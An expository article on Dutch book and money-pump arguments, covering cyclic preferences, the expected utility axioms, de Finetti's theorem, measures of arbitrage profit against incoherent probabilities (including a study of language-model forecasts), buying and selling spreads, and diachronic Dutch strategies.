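# Dutch Books, Money Pumps and the Exploitability of Decision-Making Agents

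## Agents, trades and guaranteed losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off whatever happens. A money pump is a sequence of trades with the same result. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as something like beliefs and preferences guides its choices. Both ideas come from philosophy and economics, where they mostly serve as arguments about rationality. The argument is that if the structure of someone's beliefs or preferences lets another party take their money without risk, something is wrong with that structure. Philosophers have disputed for decades whether this follows. A more practical question is who, if anyone, loses money this way.

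*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a job negotiation in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean has heard that she would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) because it pays much more, and he hints that a little money would make the switch possible. She slips him $20. He then mentions an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B), which she prefers to C because it has more prestige and pays only slightly less, and she gives him another $20 for it. She prefers A to B for the same reason, so she pays a third $20 and ends up back at contract A, having paid $60.

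She is now $60 poorer, and the dean is about to offer her contract C again. Ten rounds would cost her $600, and a hundred would cost $6,000, more than a year's salary under the contract she keeps buying back. The dean did not lie to her about the jobs, and at every step she preferred the new contract to keeping the old one and the $20.

### Preferences and betting prices

An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally, so that it would swap either for the other at no charge. The dean's scheme also requires the candidate to be willing to pay for an option he prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, perhaps a tiny one, and would therefore give up some small amount to have X instead. Without that assumption, the candidate could avoid a loss by refusing to pay for any trade.

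Preferences also differ from choices. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period of time, and particular choices as evidence for it. Somebody who picks A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday may have changed her mind on Tuesday night. The story of the dean and the candidate illustrates cyclic preferences, rather than changes of mind, only if the candidate's preferences stay the same while the dean makes his offers.

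The usual measure of a belief is a price. Under the definition Hájek gives in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the probability an agent assigns to a statement is the value, in dollars, that it places on a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If someone thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, her betting price for heads is 50 cents, meaning she is equally willing to buy or sell a $1 bet on heads at that price.

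The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey considered measuring the strength of a belief by feelings of conviction or by bets. He chose bets because people have practically no feeling about the things they take for granted. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the example of eating a slice of bread. He feels nothing in particular as he eats, but eating it shows that he is quite sure it will not poison him.

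A betting price reliably measures a person's belief only under certain conditions. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a man for his price before telling him which side of the bet he will have to take. If he knew he would be buying, he would quote a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Since he doesn't know, he does best to quote the price he thinks is fair. The stake should also be small relative to his wealth, but large enough for him to bother thinking about the bet.

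### Expected utility and its four axioms

Most choices involve both preferences and probabilities, and expected utility theory is the standard account of how the two combine. Call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a prospect. The theory is that an agent's preferences fit some assignment of numbers u, called utilities, to outcomes, such that the agent ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average:

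EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of prospect X.

The agent holds X at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least EU(Y).

A candidate with consistent preferences might assign a utility of 10 to the full professorship, 7 to the associate post and 0 to the assistant post. She holds the associate post, and another university offers her a gamble with a 60% chance of a full professorship and a 40% chance of an assistant post. The gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so she declines. If the chance of a full professorship were 80%, the expected utility would be 8 and she would accept. No utilities can represent the preferences of the candidate the dean exploited, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply that u(A) is greater than itself.

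Whether suitable utilities exist depends on the four axioms of expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, the theory describes those preferences, at least for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Davidson and colleagues mention the person asked whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*: if she cannot rank one above the other and will not call them equal either, her ranking has a gap.
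- **Transitivity.** If the agent holds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it holds X at least as good as Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, also likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers any given chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo also prefers a raffle with a 10% chance of Rome to one with a 10% chance of Oslo, if the losing tickets in both win the same book.
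- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. The orderly candidate's 80% and 60% gambles are an example. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, to gain a dollar violates the axiom.

The dean's victim has intransitive preferences, which would be a problem even without the dean. Davidson and colleagues take a rational choice to be one where the chooser prefers no other option to the one she selects. The victim cannot make such a choice, because whichever contract she signs, she would rather have one of the others. Davidson and colleagues allow that she may have a good reason for each comparison, but claim that no reasons could justify all of them together.

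In his book, Gustafsson tries to defend all four axioms with money pumps. He says he finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity.

### Dutch books, money pumps, arbitrage and bad luck

A Dutch book exploits an agent's beliefs, which the dean had no need to do because everyone knew what the contracts contained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes it as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. A supplement in the same encyclopedia gives the example of an agent who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and also 0.51 to its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on either one. If she buys both bets, she spends $1.02 and gets back $1, because exactly one of them will pay. Each bet is fair by her own probabilities, but together they guarantee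 her a loss of two cents.

A Dutch book guarantees a loss, whereas an ordinary bet can be won. A person who buys a bet for 50 cents that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads will lose 50 cents on tails but gain 50 cents on heads. If she paid 90 cents, she would lose 40 cents on average, but the bet would still not be a Dutch book because she would come out ahead on heads. A guaranteed loss can also be small. Hájek remarks that anyone would do better to take the certain loss of a penny than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. That gamble has an expected loss of $999,000, but it could not form a Dutch book by itself because there is a 0.001 chance of losing nothing.

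In economics, arbitrage is a risk-free profit, typically from a difference in price between two markets. If one dealer sells silver at $30 an ounce and another buys it at $31, a trader can buy from the first, sell to the second and make a dollar on every ounce. Each dealer may have a consistent view of what silver is worth. In a Dutch book or a money pump, by contrast, a single agent holds all the conflicting valuations. Writers don't always observe this distinction, and Hájek describes a person with circular preferences as an arbitrage opportunity.

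A sure loss is a loss that follows in every possible state of the world from the bets or trades that the agent has accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the loss is sure only in the sense that it follows if the parties place and settle the bets. Being exploitable is therefore a disposition that may or may not lead to harm. The agent with two probabilities of 0.51 loses nothing if she doesn't bet, and she would be certain to gain two cents if a bookie bought both bets from her instead of selling them to her.

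### What the exploiter knows

The dean's only useful information is how the candidate ranks the contracts. He doesn't need to know anything about the jobs or the future that she doesn't. Gustafsson requires this of any convincing money pump, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a racegoer with sensible opinions can lose money to a man who saw the favourite limping that morning. The racegoer loses because he lacks that information, so his loss is no evidence that his opinions conflict with one another.

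A coin under a cup shows why the condition matters. Suppose an agent's betting prices are 50 cents for heads and 50 cents for tails, which add up to $1 and so don't allow a Dutch book. The exploiter peeks at the coin, then sells the agent a bet on tails for 50 cents if it shows heads, or a bet on heads for the same price if it shows tails. The agent loses 50 cents however the coin has landed, even though its probabilities are exactly as they should be. This works because the exploiter sells a different bet in each case, and either bet could have won. Hájek makes the same distinction, noting that a bookie who knows all the results can take the agent's money in the circumstances that actually obtain, but that the same bets would not have lost in all other circumstances.

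A Dutch book is a fixed set of bets on which the agent loses in every state. The bookie's skill doesn't matter. Hájek adds that the bookie could be an idiot or a kindly benefactor who sells the losing combination by accident.

In a sequence of trades, it also matters whether the agent knows what the exploiter will offer next. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole arrangement in advance, which the dean's candidate did not. He concedes that an agent who looks ahead can stop the simple three-step pump partway through, but he constructs other pumps intended to work on her anyway. He also cites Rachael Briggs's suggestion that the exploiter's knowledge matters less than whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. The coin case fits that suggestion fairly well, since an agent who knew about the peeking would turn down every offer.

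### Where the arguments came from

Ramsey wrote in 1926 that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mentioned this only in passing, and commentators still disagree about what he meant it to show. The paper came out in 1931, a year after he died at the age of 26. Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea in Italy. According to Gillies, de Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928, published it in 1930, before Ramsey's paper appeared, and seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. De Finetti's 1937 paper set out his theorem connecting safety from a Dutch book with the laws of probability. The name came later, and its origin is obscure. Hájek finds "dutch book" in a 1955 paper by Lehman, as bookmakers' slang, and regards the story about canny Dutch merchants as speculation.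 Also in 1955, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, a Mr. S. pays $25 each time he accepts an offer from the department head, and the example ends before he answers the third offer. Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether they meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept for free, or only to illustrate that he would regret any choice he made. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

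### Trading for someone else

Mr. S. and the dean's candidate both pay with their own money, but brokers, purchasing departments and bidding software trade for a principal, the person or organisation they represent, which bears the gains and losses. The classical arguments don't involve a separate principal, because the party whose preferences drive the trades also bears the losses.

Suppose the candidate, who prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, sends a negotiator to see the dean. If the negotiator has the circular preferences and trades with her money, she loses $60 a round, even though nothing is wrong with her own preferences. Suppose instead that the negotiator cares only about his commission, which is 10% of the salary. He then ranks the $6,000 contract first, the $5,500 contract second and the $5,000 contract last. This ranking is complete and transitive,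 so the dean cannot lead him through a cycle of losing trades. But he comes back with the $6,000 assistant professorship, the contract she wanted least.

If a negotiator has circular preferences but no authority to make payments, his client loses no money in fees as he trades one contract for another. However, she is left with whichever contract he holds when the other party stops offering trades.

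## Dutch books against inconsistent probabilities

The agent in William Talbott's example assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. If the statement is that it will rain tomorrow, the agent's two bets turn out as follows.

| | $1 bet on rain, bought for 51¢ | $1 bet on no rain, bought for 51¢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +49¢ | −51¢ | −2¢ |
| No rain | −51¢ | +49¢ | −2¢ |

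Neither probability is wrong by itself, since 0.51 for rain is fine if the agent assigns 0.49 to no rain. If both probabilities were 0.49, the exploiter would buy the two bets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1. The exploiter can guarantee a profit by buying or selling both bets unless the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

The laws of probability for a finite set of statements can be written as three rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to exploit an agent who breaks any of them.

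- **Probabilities lie between 0 and 1.** An agent with a probability of 1.1 for rain will pay $1.10 for a bet that can never return more than $1. An agent with a probability of −0.1 will pay someone 10 cents to accept a free bet on rain.
- **A statement that must be true has probability 1.** An agent with a probability of 0.9 for "it will rain or it won't" will sell a bet on it for 90 cents, and then has to pay out $1.
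- **Probabilities of exclusive statements add up.** If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

It takes three bets to exploit a failure of additivity. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of stock returns, measured in standard deviations. One model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

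The exploiter is hypothetical, since nobody could actually bet against the model. It buys a $1 bet on each narrow range, for 78.33 cents in total, and sells a $1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents, which leaves it 3.34 cents ahead. If the return falls in either narrow range, the exploiter collects $1 on that bet and pays out $1 on the wide range. If the return falls outside both, none of the bets pays. The exploiter keeps the 3.34 cents in every case. If the wide range had been priced too low instead of too high, the exploiter would have reversed all three trades.

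### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

An agent's probabilities are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. De Finetti proved that if an agent's probabilities for a finite set of statements are incoherent, some set of bets at those probabilities guarantees the agent a loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set of bets exists if the probabilities are coherent.

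Conversely, if an agent's prices fit some probability distribution, nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. Under that distribution, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero, and so does any combination of them. A set of bets that lost the agent money in every outcome would have a negative average gain, so no such set exists.

A Dutch book argument for coherence needs both the Dutch book theorem, which shows that incoherent agents are exploitable, and its converse, which shows that coherent agents are not. If coherent agents were exploitable too, obeying the laws of probability would not protect anyone from a Dutch book, so the possibility of one would be no reason to obey them.

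The proof of the theorem is geometrical. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, presents it and credits the approach to de Finetti. The agent's probabilities for rain and no rain form a point on a graph. If it rains, the truth is the point (1, 0), because "rain" is true and "no rain" is false. If it stays dry, the truth is (0, 1). Any coherent forecast is a weighted average of these two points, so the coherent forecasts form the line segment between them. The agent's forecast, (0.51, 0.51), is not on that segment.

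With more statements, the coherent forecasts form a larger shape, but the shape is always convex, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For any point outside the shape, there is a flat boundary with the point on one side and the shape on the other. The numbers that define this boundary are the stakes of a Dutch book.

In the rain example, the line x + y = 1.01 is such a boundary, because the coordinates of every coherent forecast add up to 1 and the coordinates of the agent's forecast add up to 1.02. Both x and y have a coefficient of 1, so the exploiter sells the agent one bet of each kind. In the stock example, the three possible points, (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), all satisfy x + y − z = 0. For the model's forecast, x + y − z is −0.0334. The coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, so the exploiter buys bets on the two narrow ranges and sells a bet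 on the wide one.

Both halves of the result depend on which outcomes count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent could give probability 1 to every truth of propositional logic and still face a sure loss by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". If the list of possible outcomes leaves out objects that are red and green all over, the agent's probabilities are incoherent and the theorem covers this case. But with a stricter list, the agent has to know more to be coherent.

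### How much an exploiter can take

The theorem treats a forecast that is off by 0.0001 and one that is off by 0.4 alike. The arbitrage profit distinguishes them. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for statement i, and let bᵢ be the stake that the exploiter places on it, with a negative stake meaning a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The definition that Andrews and Sarkar use is:

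Arbitrage profit is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee by trading against an agent's probabilities. The agent buys or sells bet i at a price equal to its probability pᵢ, and the bet pays Mᵢⱼ in outcome j. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each bet, where a negative stake means selling the bet, and the absolute values of the stakes sum to at most 1. The bettor's guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome, so the arbitrage profit is max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

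The sum inside the brackets is the exploiter's profit in outcome j. The minimum is the profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is the highest such profit over all sets of bets. The result can't be negative, because the exploiter can always place no bets.

The condition Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 caps the total stakes at $1. Without it, an exploiter who could make 2 cents with $1 bets could make $2 with $100 bets, and the maximum profit would be infinite for every incoherent agent. With the cap, the exploiter does best in the rain example by selling two 50-cent bets, for an arbitrage profit of $0.01. In the stock example, the exploiter does best by splitting the dollar into three equal stakes, for an arbitrage profit of about $0.0111.

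These numbers also measure how far each forecast is from being coherent. The nearest coherent forecast to (0.51, 0.51) is (0.50, 0.50), which changes each probability by 0.01. In the stock example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which change each of the model's answers by 0.0111. In general:

Arbitrage profit = min over distributions π of [ max over statements i of |π(i) − pᵢ| ],

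where π(i) is the probability of statement i under the distribution π. In words, it is the largest correction that any of the agent's probabilities needs, if the agent corrects them in the way that keeps this largest correction as small as possible.

The exploiter can't make more than this. Suppose some coherent forecast is within 0.01 of the agent's probability for every statement. If that forecast were right, no bet or combination of bets could earn the exploiter more than 1 cent on average per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit, so it is also at most 1 cent. The exploiter can reach this limit because, by the minimax theorem, it does as well choosing its stakes first as it would if it saw the distribution first and put the whole dollar on the most mispriced statement.

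*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a similar proof and credits the result to older work, including that of Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Their *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) measured incoherence by dividing the sure loss by the amount that one of the two parties had put up, which gave one rate from the bookmaker's point of view and another from the gambler's. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) added a neutral point of view. Two such rates are comparable only if they use the same divisor. For example, the 2-cent loss on rain is 1% of the $2 total stakes but almost 2% of the $1.02 that the agent paid.

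A forecast with a low arbitrage profit can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The arbitrage profit also depends on which questions the exploiter asks, and adding a question can raise it but never lower it.

### Why a full check is hard

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal will each vote yes or no on a motion, and an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of three statements: that Ann and Bob will vote differently, that Bob and Cal will, and that Ann and Cal will. At most two of these statements can be true, because at least two of the three people must vote the same way. The agent will therefore pay $2.70 for three $1 bets, one on each statement, that together return at most $2. Checking the statements two at a time would not reveal the problem, since any two of them can be true or false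 in any combination.

Finding a Dutch book of this kind means looking at many statements together, and the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. As Dragonevskiy explains, a computer can check every group of statements up to some fixed size in a reasonable time, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

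A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives an example of why a Dutch book can be hard to detect. A seller lists n descriptions of how things might turn out and sells a bet on each one that costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if the description is true. The seller takes in $n, and so loses money overall if even one description is true. The seller therefore faces a sure loss exactly when the descriptions cover every possibility, which can be very hard to determine for a long list of complicated descriptions.

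The difficulty affects the exploiter too, because it must find the Dutch book before it can offer the bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kennedy and Chihara pointed out in 1979 that an agent's incoherence may be safe in practice if exploiting it would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

### From a sure loss to irrationality

De Finetti's theorem is a piece of mathematics and doesn't mention rationality. To get from the theorem to the conclusion that rational agents have coherent probabilities, one needs further premises. Dividing the argument roughly as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* does gives four:

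1. An agent with probability p for a statement should be willing to buy or sell a $1 bet on it for p dollars.
2. An agent who should pay x for one bet and y for another should pay x + y for the two together. (Philosophers call this the Package Principle.)
3. At these prices, incoherent probabilities lead to a set of bets with a sure loss, and coherent ones never do.
4. It is irrational to accept a sure loss that one could have avoided.

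An agent can have beliefs and refuse to bet on them. Some versions of the argument assume that an agent will accept any bet at its own price, but this is false of most people. Jackson and Pargetter instead imagined an agent who must post prices and let an opponent choose the stakes and the side of each bet. Posting incoherent prices would then be dangerous if the opponent wanted to win. But this is a reason to post coherent prices, and the agent could do that even if they didn't match its beliefs.

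Mathematical statements cause a different problem, because they are true in every possible outcome or in none, so the only coherent probabilities for them are 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has no time to work out whether a certain 200-digit number is prime. A probability of 0.5 might be a sensible response to her evidence. But if the number is prime, anyone who pays her 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is prime makes a sure profit of 50 cents. She could avoid the risk of a sure loss only by guessing 0 or 1 and being right, which would be a strange thing for rationality to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases like this to argue that rational beliefs and betting prices can differ. It is also doubtful whether this is exploitation in the classical sense, because the exploiter has to know whether the number is prime and the agent doesn't.

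Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, restate de Finetti's principle without an opponent, as a condition on one person's preferences at one time. It therefore no longer matters whether she would anticipate the exploitation or refuse to bet. But the condition still concerns combinations of bets, so it relies on an assumption about how the value of a combination relates to the value of its parts.

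One objection to Dutch book arguments is that bets that are acceptable singly may not be acceptable together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 of it for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win the price of a magazine, but he won't accept both, because he could lose everything and have to walk home. Henry Kyburg raised the objection in a 1978 paper, and Frederic Schick's "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) made it prominent.

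One reply is to make the stakes small, or to measure them in units of utility instead of dollars, so that losing one bet doesn't make the next loss more painful. This solves the bus fare problem, but the agent in the rain example has a simpler way to avoid the loss. She can notice that the two bets together will pay exactly $1 and refuse to pay $1.02 for them. If she already owns the bet on rain, she can refuse to pay 51 cents for the bet on no rain.

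To do this, however, she needs to know about the first bet when someone offers her the second. An agent who prices each bet in isolation, or who has forgotten the earlier ones, can't avoid the loss this way. Schick's objection therefore weakens the claim that incoherent beliefs commit an agent to a sure loss more than it weakens the claim that they can lead to one. Brad Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), doesn't claim that everyone must accept the Dutch book argument's conclusion, but he thinks that most critics underrate the argument.

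Diecidue and Wakker show that if the principle applies only to combinations of bets that don't hedge one another, it no longer rules out probabilities that fail to add up. A bet on rain and a bet on no rain hedge each other perfectly, so the restricted principle wouldn't allow anyone to combine them against the agent.

The Dutch book argument counts an incoherent agent's sure losses against it but ignores the sure gains it could make. Hájek used those gains to build a parallel argument, the "Czech Book Argument". If an agent's probabilities are incoherent, some set of bets at its own prices gives it a sure gain, and if they are coherent, no set does. Giving up the chance of a sure gain seems irrational, so the argument concludes that the agent ought to be incoherent. If the original argument is good, it's hard to see what is wrong with this one.

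Hájek's proposed repair is to include bets at prices better than the agent's own, since she will accept those as well as bets at exactly her own price. Suppose a coherent agent has a probability of 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If someone sells her both bets for 49 cents each, she gains 2 cents for certain, so a coherent agent can have a sure gain. She can't have a sure loss, though, because she accepts only bets with an average gain of zero or more by her own probabilities, and a combination of such bets can't lose in every outcome.

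This breaks the symmetry between the two arguments, although an incoherent agent could still be lucky in the bets that people offer her. An opponent who is trying to make money will give her a sure gain only by mistake. Philosophers who don't want rationality to depend on who an agent bets against tend to treat the loss as merely a sign that her evaluations are inconsistent.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

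So far the agent has bought and sold each bet at a single price, which most dealers avoid doing. In Peter Walley's 1991 theory, an agent has a lower and an upper probability for each statement. The lower is the most it will pay for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the upper is the least it will sell that bet for. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's result that the agent avoids sure loss if and only if at least one coherent forecast lies between its lower and upper probabilities for every statement.

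Suppose an agent will buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains for up to 48 cents and sell one for 54 cents or more, and has the same two prices for a bet on no rain. The middle of each range is 51 cents, as in the original example, but the exploiter can no longer make a profit. If the exploiter sells the agent both bets, it gets 96 cents and pays out $1. If it buys both, it pays $1.08 and collects $1. The coherent forecast of 0.5 for each outcome lies inside both ranges.

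Even a wide spread between buying and selling prices doesn't protect an agent if the buying prices are too high or the selling prices too low. Suppose exactly one of two bets will pay $1, and an agent buys either for 51 cents and sells either for 60 cents. The agent will buy both, paying $1.02 for a sure $1. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, extended their rates of loss and profit to agents with separate buying and selling prices.

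The distance formula also gives the spread an agent needs. Suppose the agent sets its buying prices by subtracting a margin from each of its probabilities, and its selling prices by adding the same margin. The smallest margin that avoids a sure loss equals the arbitrage profit available against those probabilities, which is 1 cent per $1 bet in the rain example and 1.11 cents in the stock example.

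A spread makes an agent turn down good trades. An agent who buys a bet on rain for at most 48 cents and sells it for at least 54 cents will decline to buy it for 50 cents, even though she would gain a cent on average if the chance of rain were 51%. If someone offers her a bet on rain and a bet against rain for 49 cents each and she considers them one at a time, she declines both and misses a sure gain of 2 cents. She could make herself completely safe by buying only at zero and selling only at $1, but she would then trade only with people who could not profit from the trade.

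The agent can avoid some of this cost. Buying a bet on no rain for 48 cents has the same result as selling a bet on rain for 52 cents: she gains 52 cents if it stays dry and loses 48 cents if it rains. Since she is willing to do the first, she can lower her selling price for rain from 54 cents to 52 cents without risking a sure loss. In Walley's theory, the natural extension of an agent's prices is the set of prices she reaches by working out all such implications. Here, it is a buying price of 48 cents and a selling price of 52 cents for each bet.

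## Dutch books over time and between agents

All the bets so far used prices an agent quotes at one time. An agent whose prices are coherent on Sunday and again on Monday can still face a sure loss, because an exploiter can trade with her on both days. Whether she faces one depends on how she changes her probabilities when she learns something.

The standard rule for such changes is conditionalization. An agent's conditional probability for H given E is her probability that both are true, divided by her probability for E:

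P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Under the rule of conditionalization, an agent who learns E and nothing else should take P(H | E), her earlier probability for H given E, as her new probability for H. P(H | E) is also her price for a conditional bet on H that pays $1 if she wins and is called off, with her money back, if E is false.

*Handout for Phil 4300* gives an example from American football in which the Minnesota Vikings are about to play for a place in the Super Bowl. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to their reaching the Super Bowl and 0.3 to their winning it. They can't win it without reaching it, so her conditional probability that they win, given that they reach it, is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If she learns only that they have reached it, she should raise her probability that they will win from 0.3 to 0.6.

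### Lewis's Dutch strategy

Suppose this agent instead announces that if the Vikings reach the Super Bowl, she will give them a probability of 0.5 of winning it. David Lewis proved that an agent with such a plan faces a sure loss. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version came out only in 1999. Philosophers call the scheme a Dutch strategy because the exploiter starts with a rule for which bets to offer when, rather than a fixed list of bets.

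Before the game, the exploiter sells the agent a $1 bet on the Vikings winning the Super Bowl, conditional on their reaching it, for 60 cents. It also sells her a side bet for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if they reach the Super Bowl. If they do, the exploiter buys the first bet back for 50 cents. Each trade is at the price the agent considers fair at the time.

| | Conditional bet, bought for 60¢ | Same bet, sold back for 50¢ | Side bet | Total |
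|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikings reach the Super Bowl and win | +40¢ | −50¢ | +5¢ | −5¢ |
| Vikings reach the Super Bowl and lose | −60¢ | +50¢ | +5¢ | −5¢ |
| Vikings don't reach the Super Bowl | 0 | no trade | −5¢ | −5¢ |

Buying at 60 cents and selling at 50 costs her 10 cents, but only if the Vikings get through. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases. In general, the sure loss per $1 bet is the gap between the conditional probability and the planned one, multiplied by the probability of the evidence, here 0.10 × 0.5 = $0.05. If she planned to move to 0.7 instead, the exploiter would buy the conditional bet from her for 60 cents and sell it back for 70, with the same side bet. Talbott gives an example of this second kind. The gap is also 0.10, but the evidence has a probability of only 0.2, so his agent loses 2 cents.

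The exploiter can do this without conditional bets. It can sell the agent two bets for 30 cents each. One pays $1 if the Vikings reach and win the Super Bowl, and the other pays 60 cents if they don't reach it. If they don't reach it, she gets her 60 cents back, and if they do, she has paid 60 cents for a $1 bet that they win.

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no Dutch strategy of this kind works against a coherent agent who conditionalizes. After learning E, she gives a bet the same price she would have given it beforehand on the condition that E was true. Any later trade with the exploiter is therefore fair by her earlier probabilities too, and bets that are all fair by the same coherent probabilities can't form a Dutch book.

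### What the exploiter has to know

The exploiter must choose its side of the first bet before the game, so it needs to know whether the agent's later price will be above or below 60 cents. It also needs to know roughly how far from 60 cents that price will be in order to size the side bet, because a side bet that won the agent more than 10 cents would leave her ahead if the Vikings got through. These are facts about the agent's plan, not about football, so the exploiter doesn't need to know more about the world than she does.

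Changing one's mind is not enough to create a Dutch strategy. *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (Gallow, 2019) describes an agent who gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and buys a $1 bet on it for 60 cents. New evidence lowers her probability to 0.4, and she buys a $1 bet against the statement, also for 60 cents. She has paid $1.20 for two bets that together return $1. But nobody could have arranged this beforehand without knowing that the evidence would lower her probability, because she wouldn't have bought the second bet if the evidence had raised it.

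An agent with no plan escapes for the same reason. Suppose she will wait and see what she thinks after the game. An exploiter that sells her the conditional bet for 60 cents can't buy it back at a profit if her price rises to 70, and is left with a bet it may lose. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out this limit of Lewis's argument in 1989. Gallow notes that even an agent who picks her new probabilities at random is safe, and the *Handout for Phil 4300* adds that agents are safe if they keep their plan secret, or announce one and don't follow it. An exploiter that could predict an agent's changes of mind would not need her to announce a plan, but it would know something she doesn't.

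Picking probabilities at random is surely a worse way to learn than following a slightly wrong rule, yet only the rule-follower is exploitable. So Lewis's theorem gives at best a reason not to adopt any rule other than conditionalization, and no reason to adopt a rule at all.

The agent might also doubt that she will keep to her plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exploiter can sometimes still guarantee her a loss by using bets on whether she does. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her price will drop to 50 cents if the Vikings get through. The exploiter makes its bets depend on both the Vikings getting through and her price dropping, which have a joint probability of 0.4. If her probability of a win given both events is still 0.6, her sure loss is 0.10 × 0.4, or 4 cents.

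Skyrms, in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* (1993), denied that an agent who knows the whole scheme could stop it by refusing the first two bets. His persistent exploiter will offer to buy the Super Bowl bet after the game whether or not she bets beforehand. In the version that Rabinowicz (2014) describes in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, the exploiter also makes each bet slightly better than fair.

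Suppose it adds a cent to each of the three football bets. An agent who accepts all three loses 2 cents if the Vikings get through and 3 cents if they don't. If she refuses the first two, she will still sell the third for 51 cents when it comes, because her price will be 50 by then. By her present probabilities, the prospect of that sale costs her 4.5 cents on average. Taking the first two bets as well reduces her average loss to 2.5 cents, so she prefers to take them, even though she is then certain to lose.

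She would avoid the loss if she decided on all three bets together and kept to that decision. Rabinowicz concludes that these schemes work only on people who decide bet by bet. Since it is hard to make all future decisions in advance, he thinks the arguments over time give people more reason to obey the rules than the arguments about bets at a single time do.

### Evidence that overlaps, and evidence that is false

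Lewis's theorem also requires that the pieces of evidence the agent might learn exclude one another and cover every case, as Gallow explains. "The Vikings got through" and "the Vikings didn't get through" meet this condition, but some other sets of possible evidence don't.

Suppose an object in a closed room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/3. She will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical, and nothing more. If she conditionalizes, her probability for the green sphere will rise to 1/2 in either case. The exploiter can therefore buy a $1 bet on the green sphere from her for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back to her for 50 cents afterwards. Conditionalizing makes her lose 17 cents whatever she learns.

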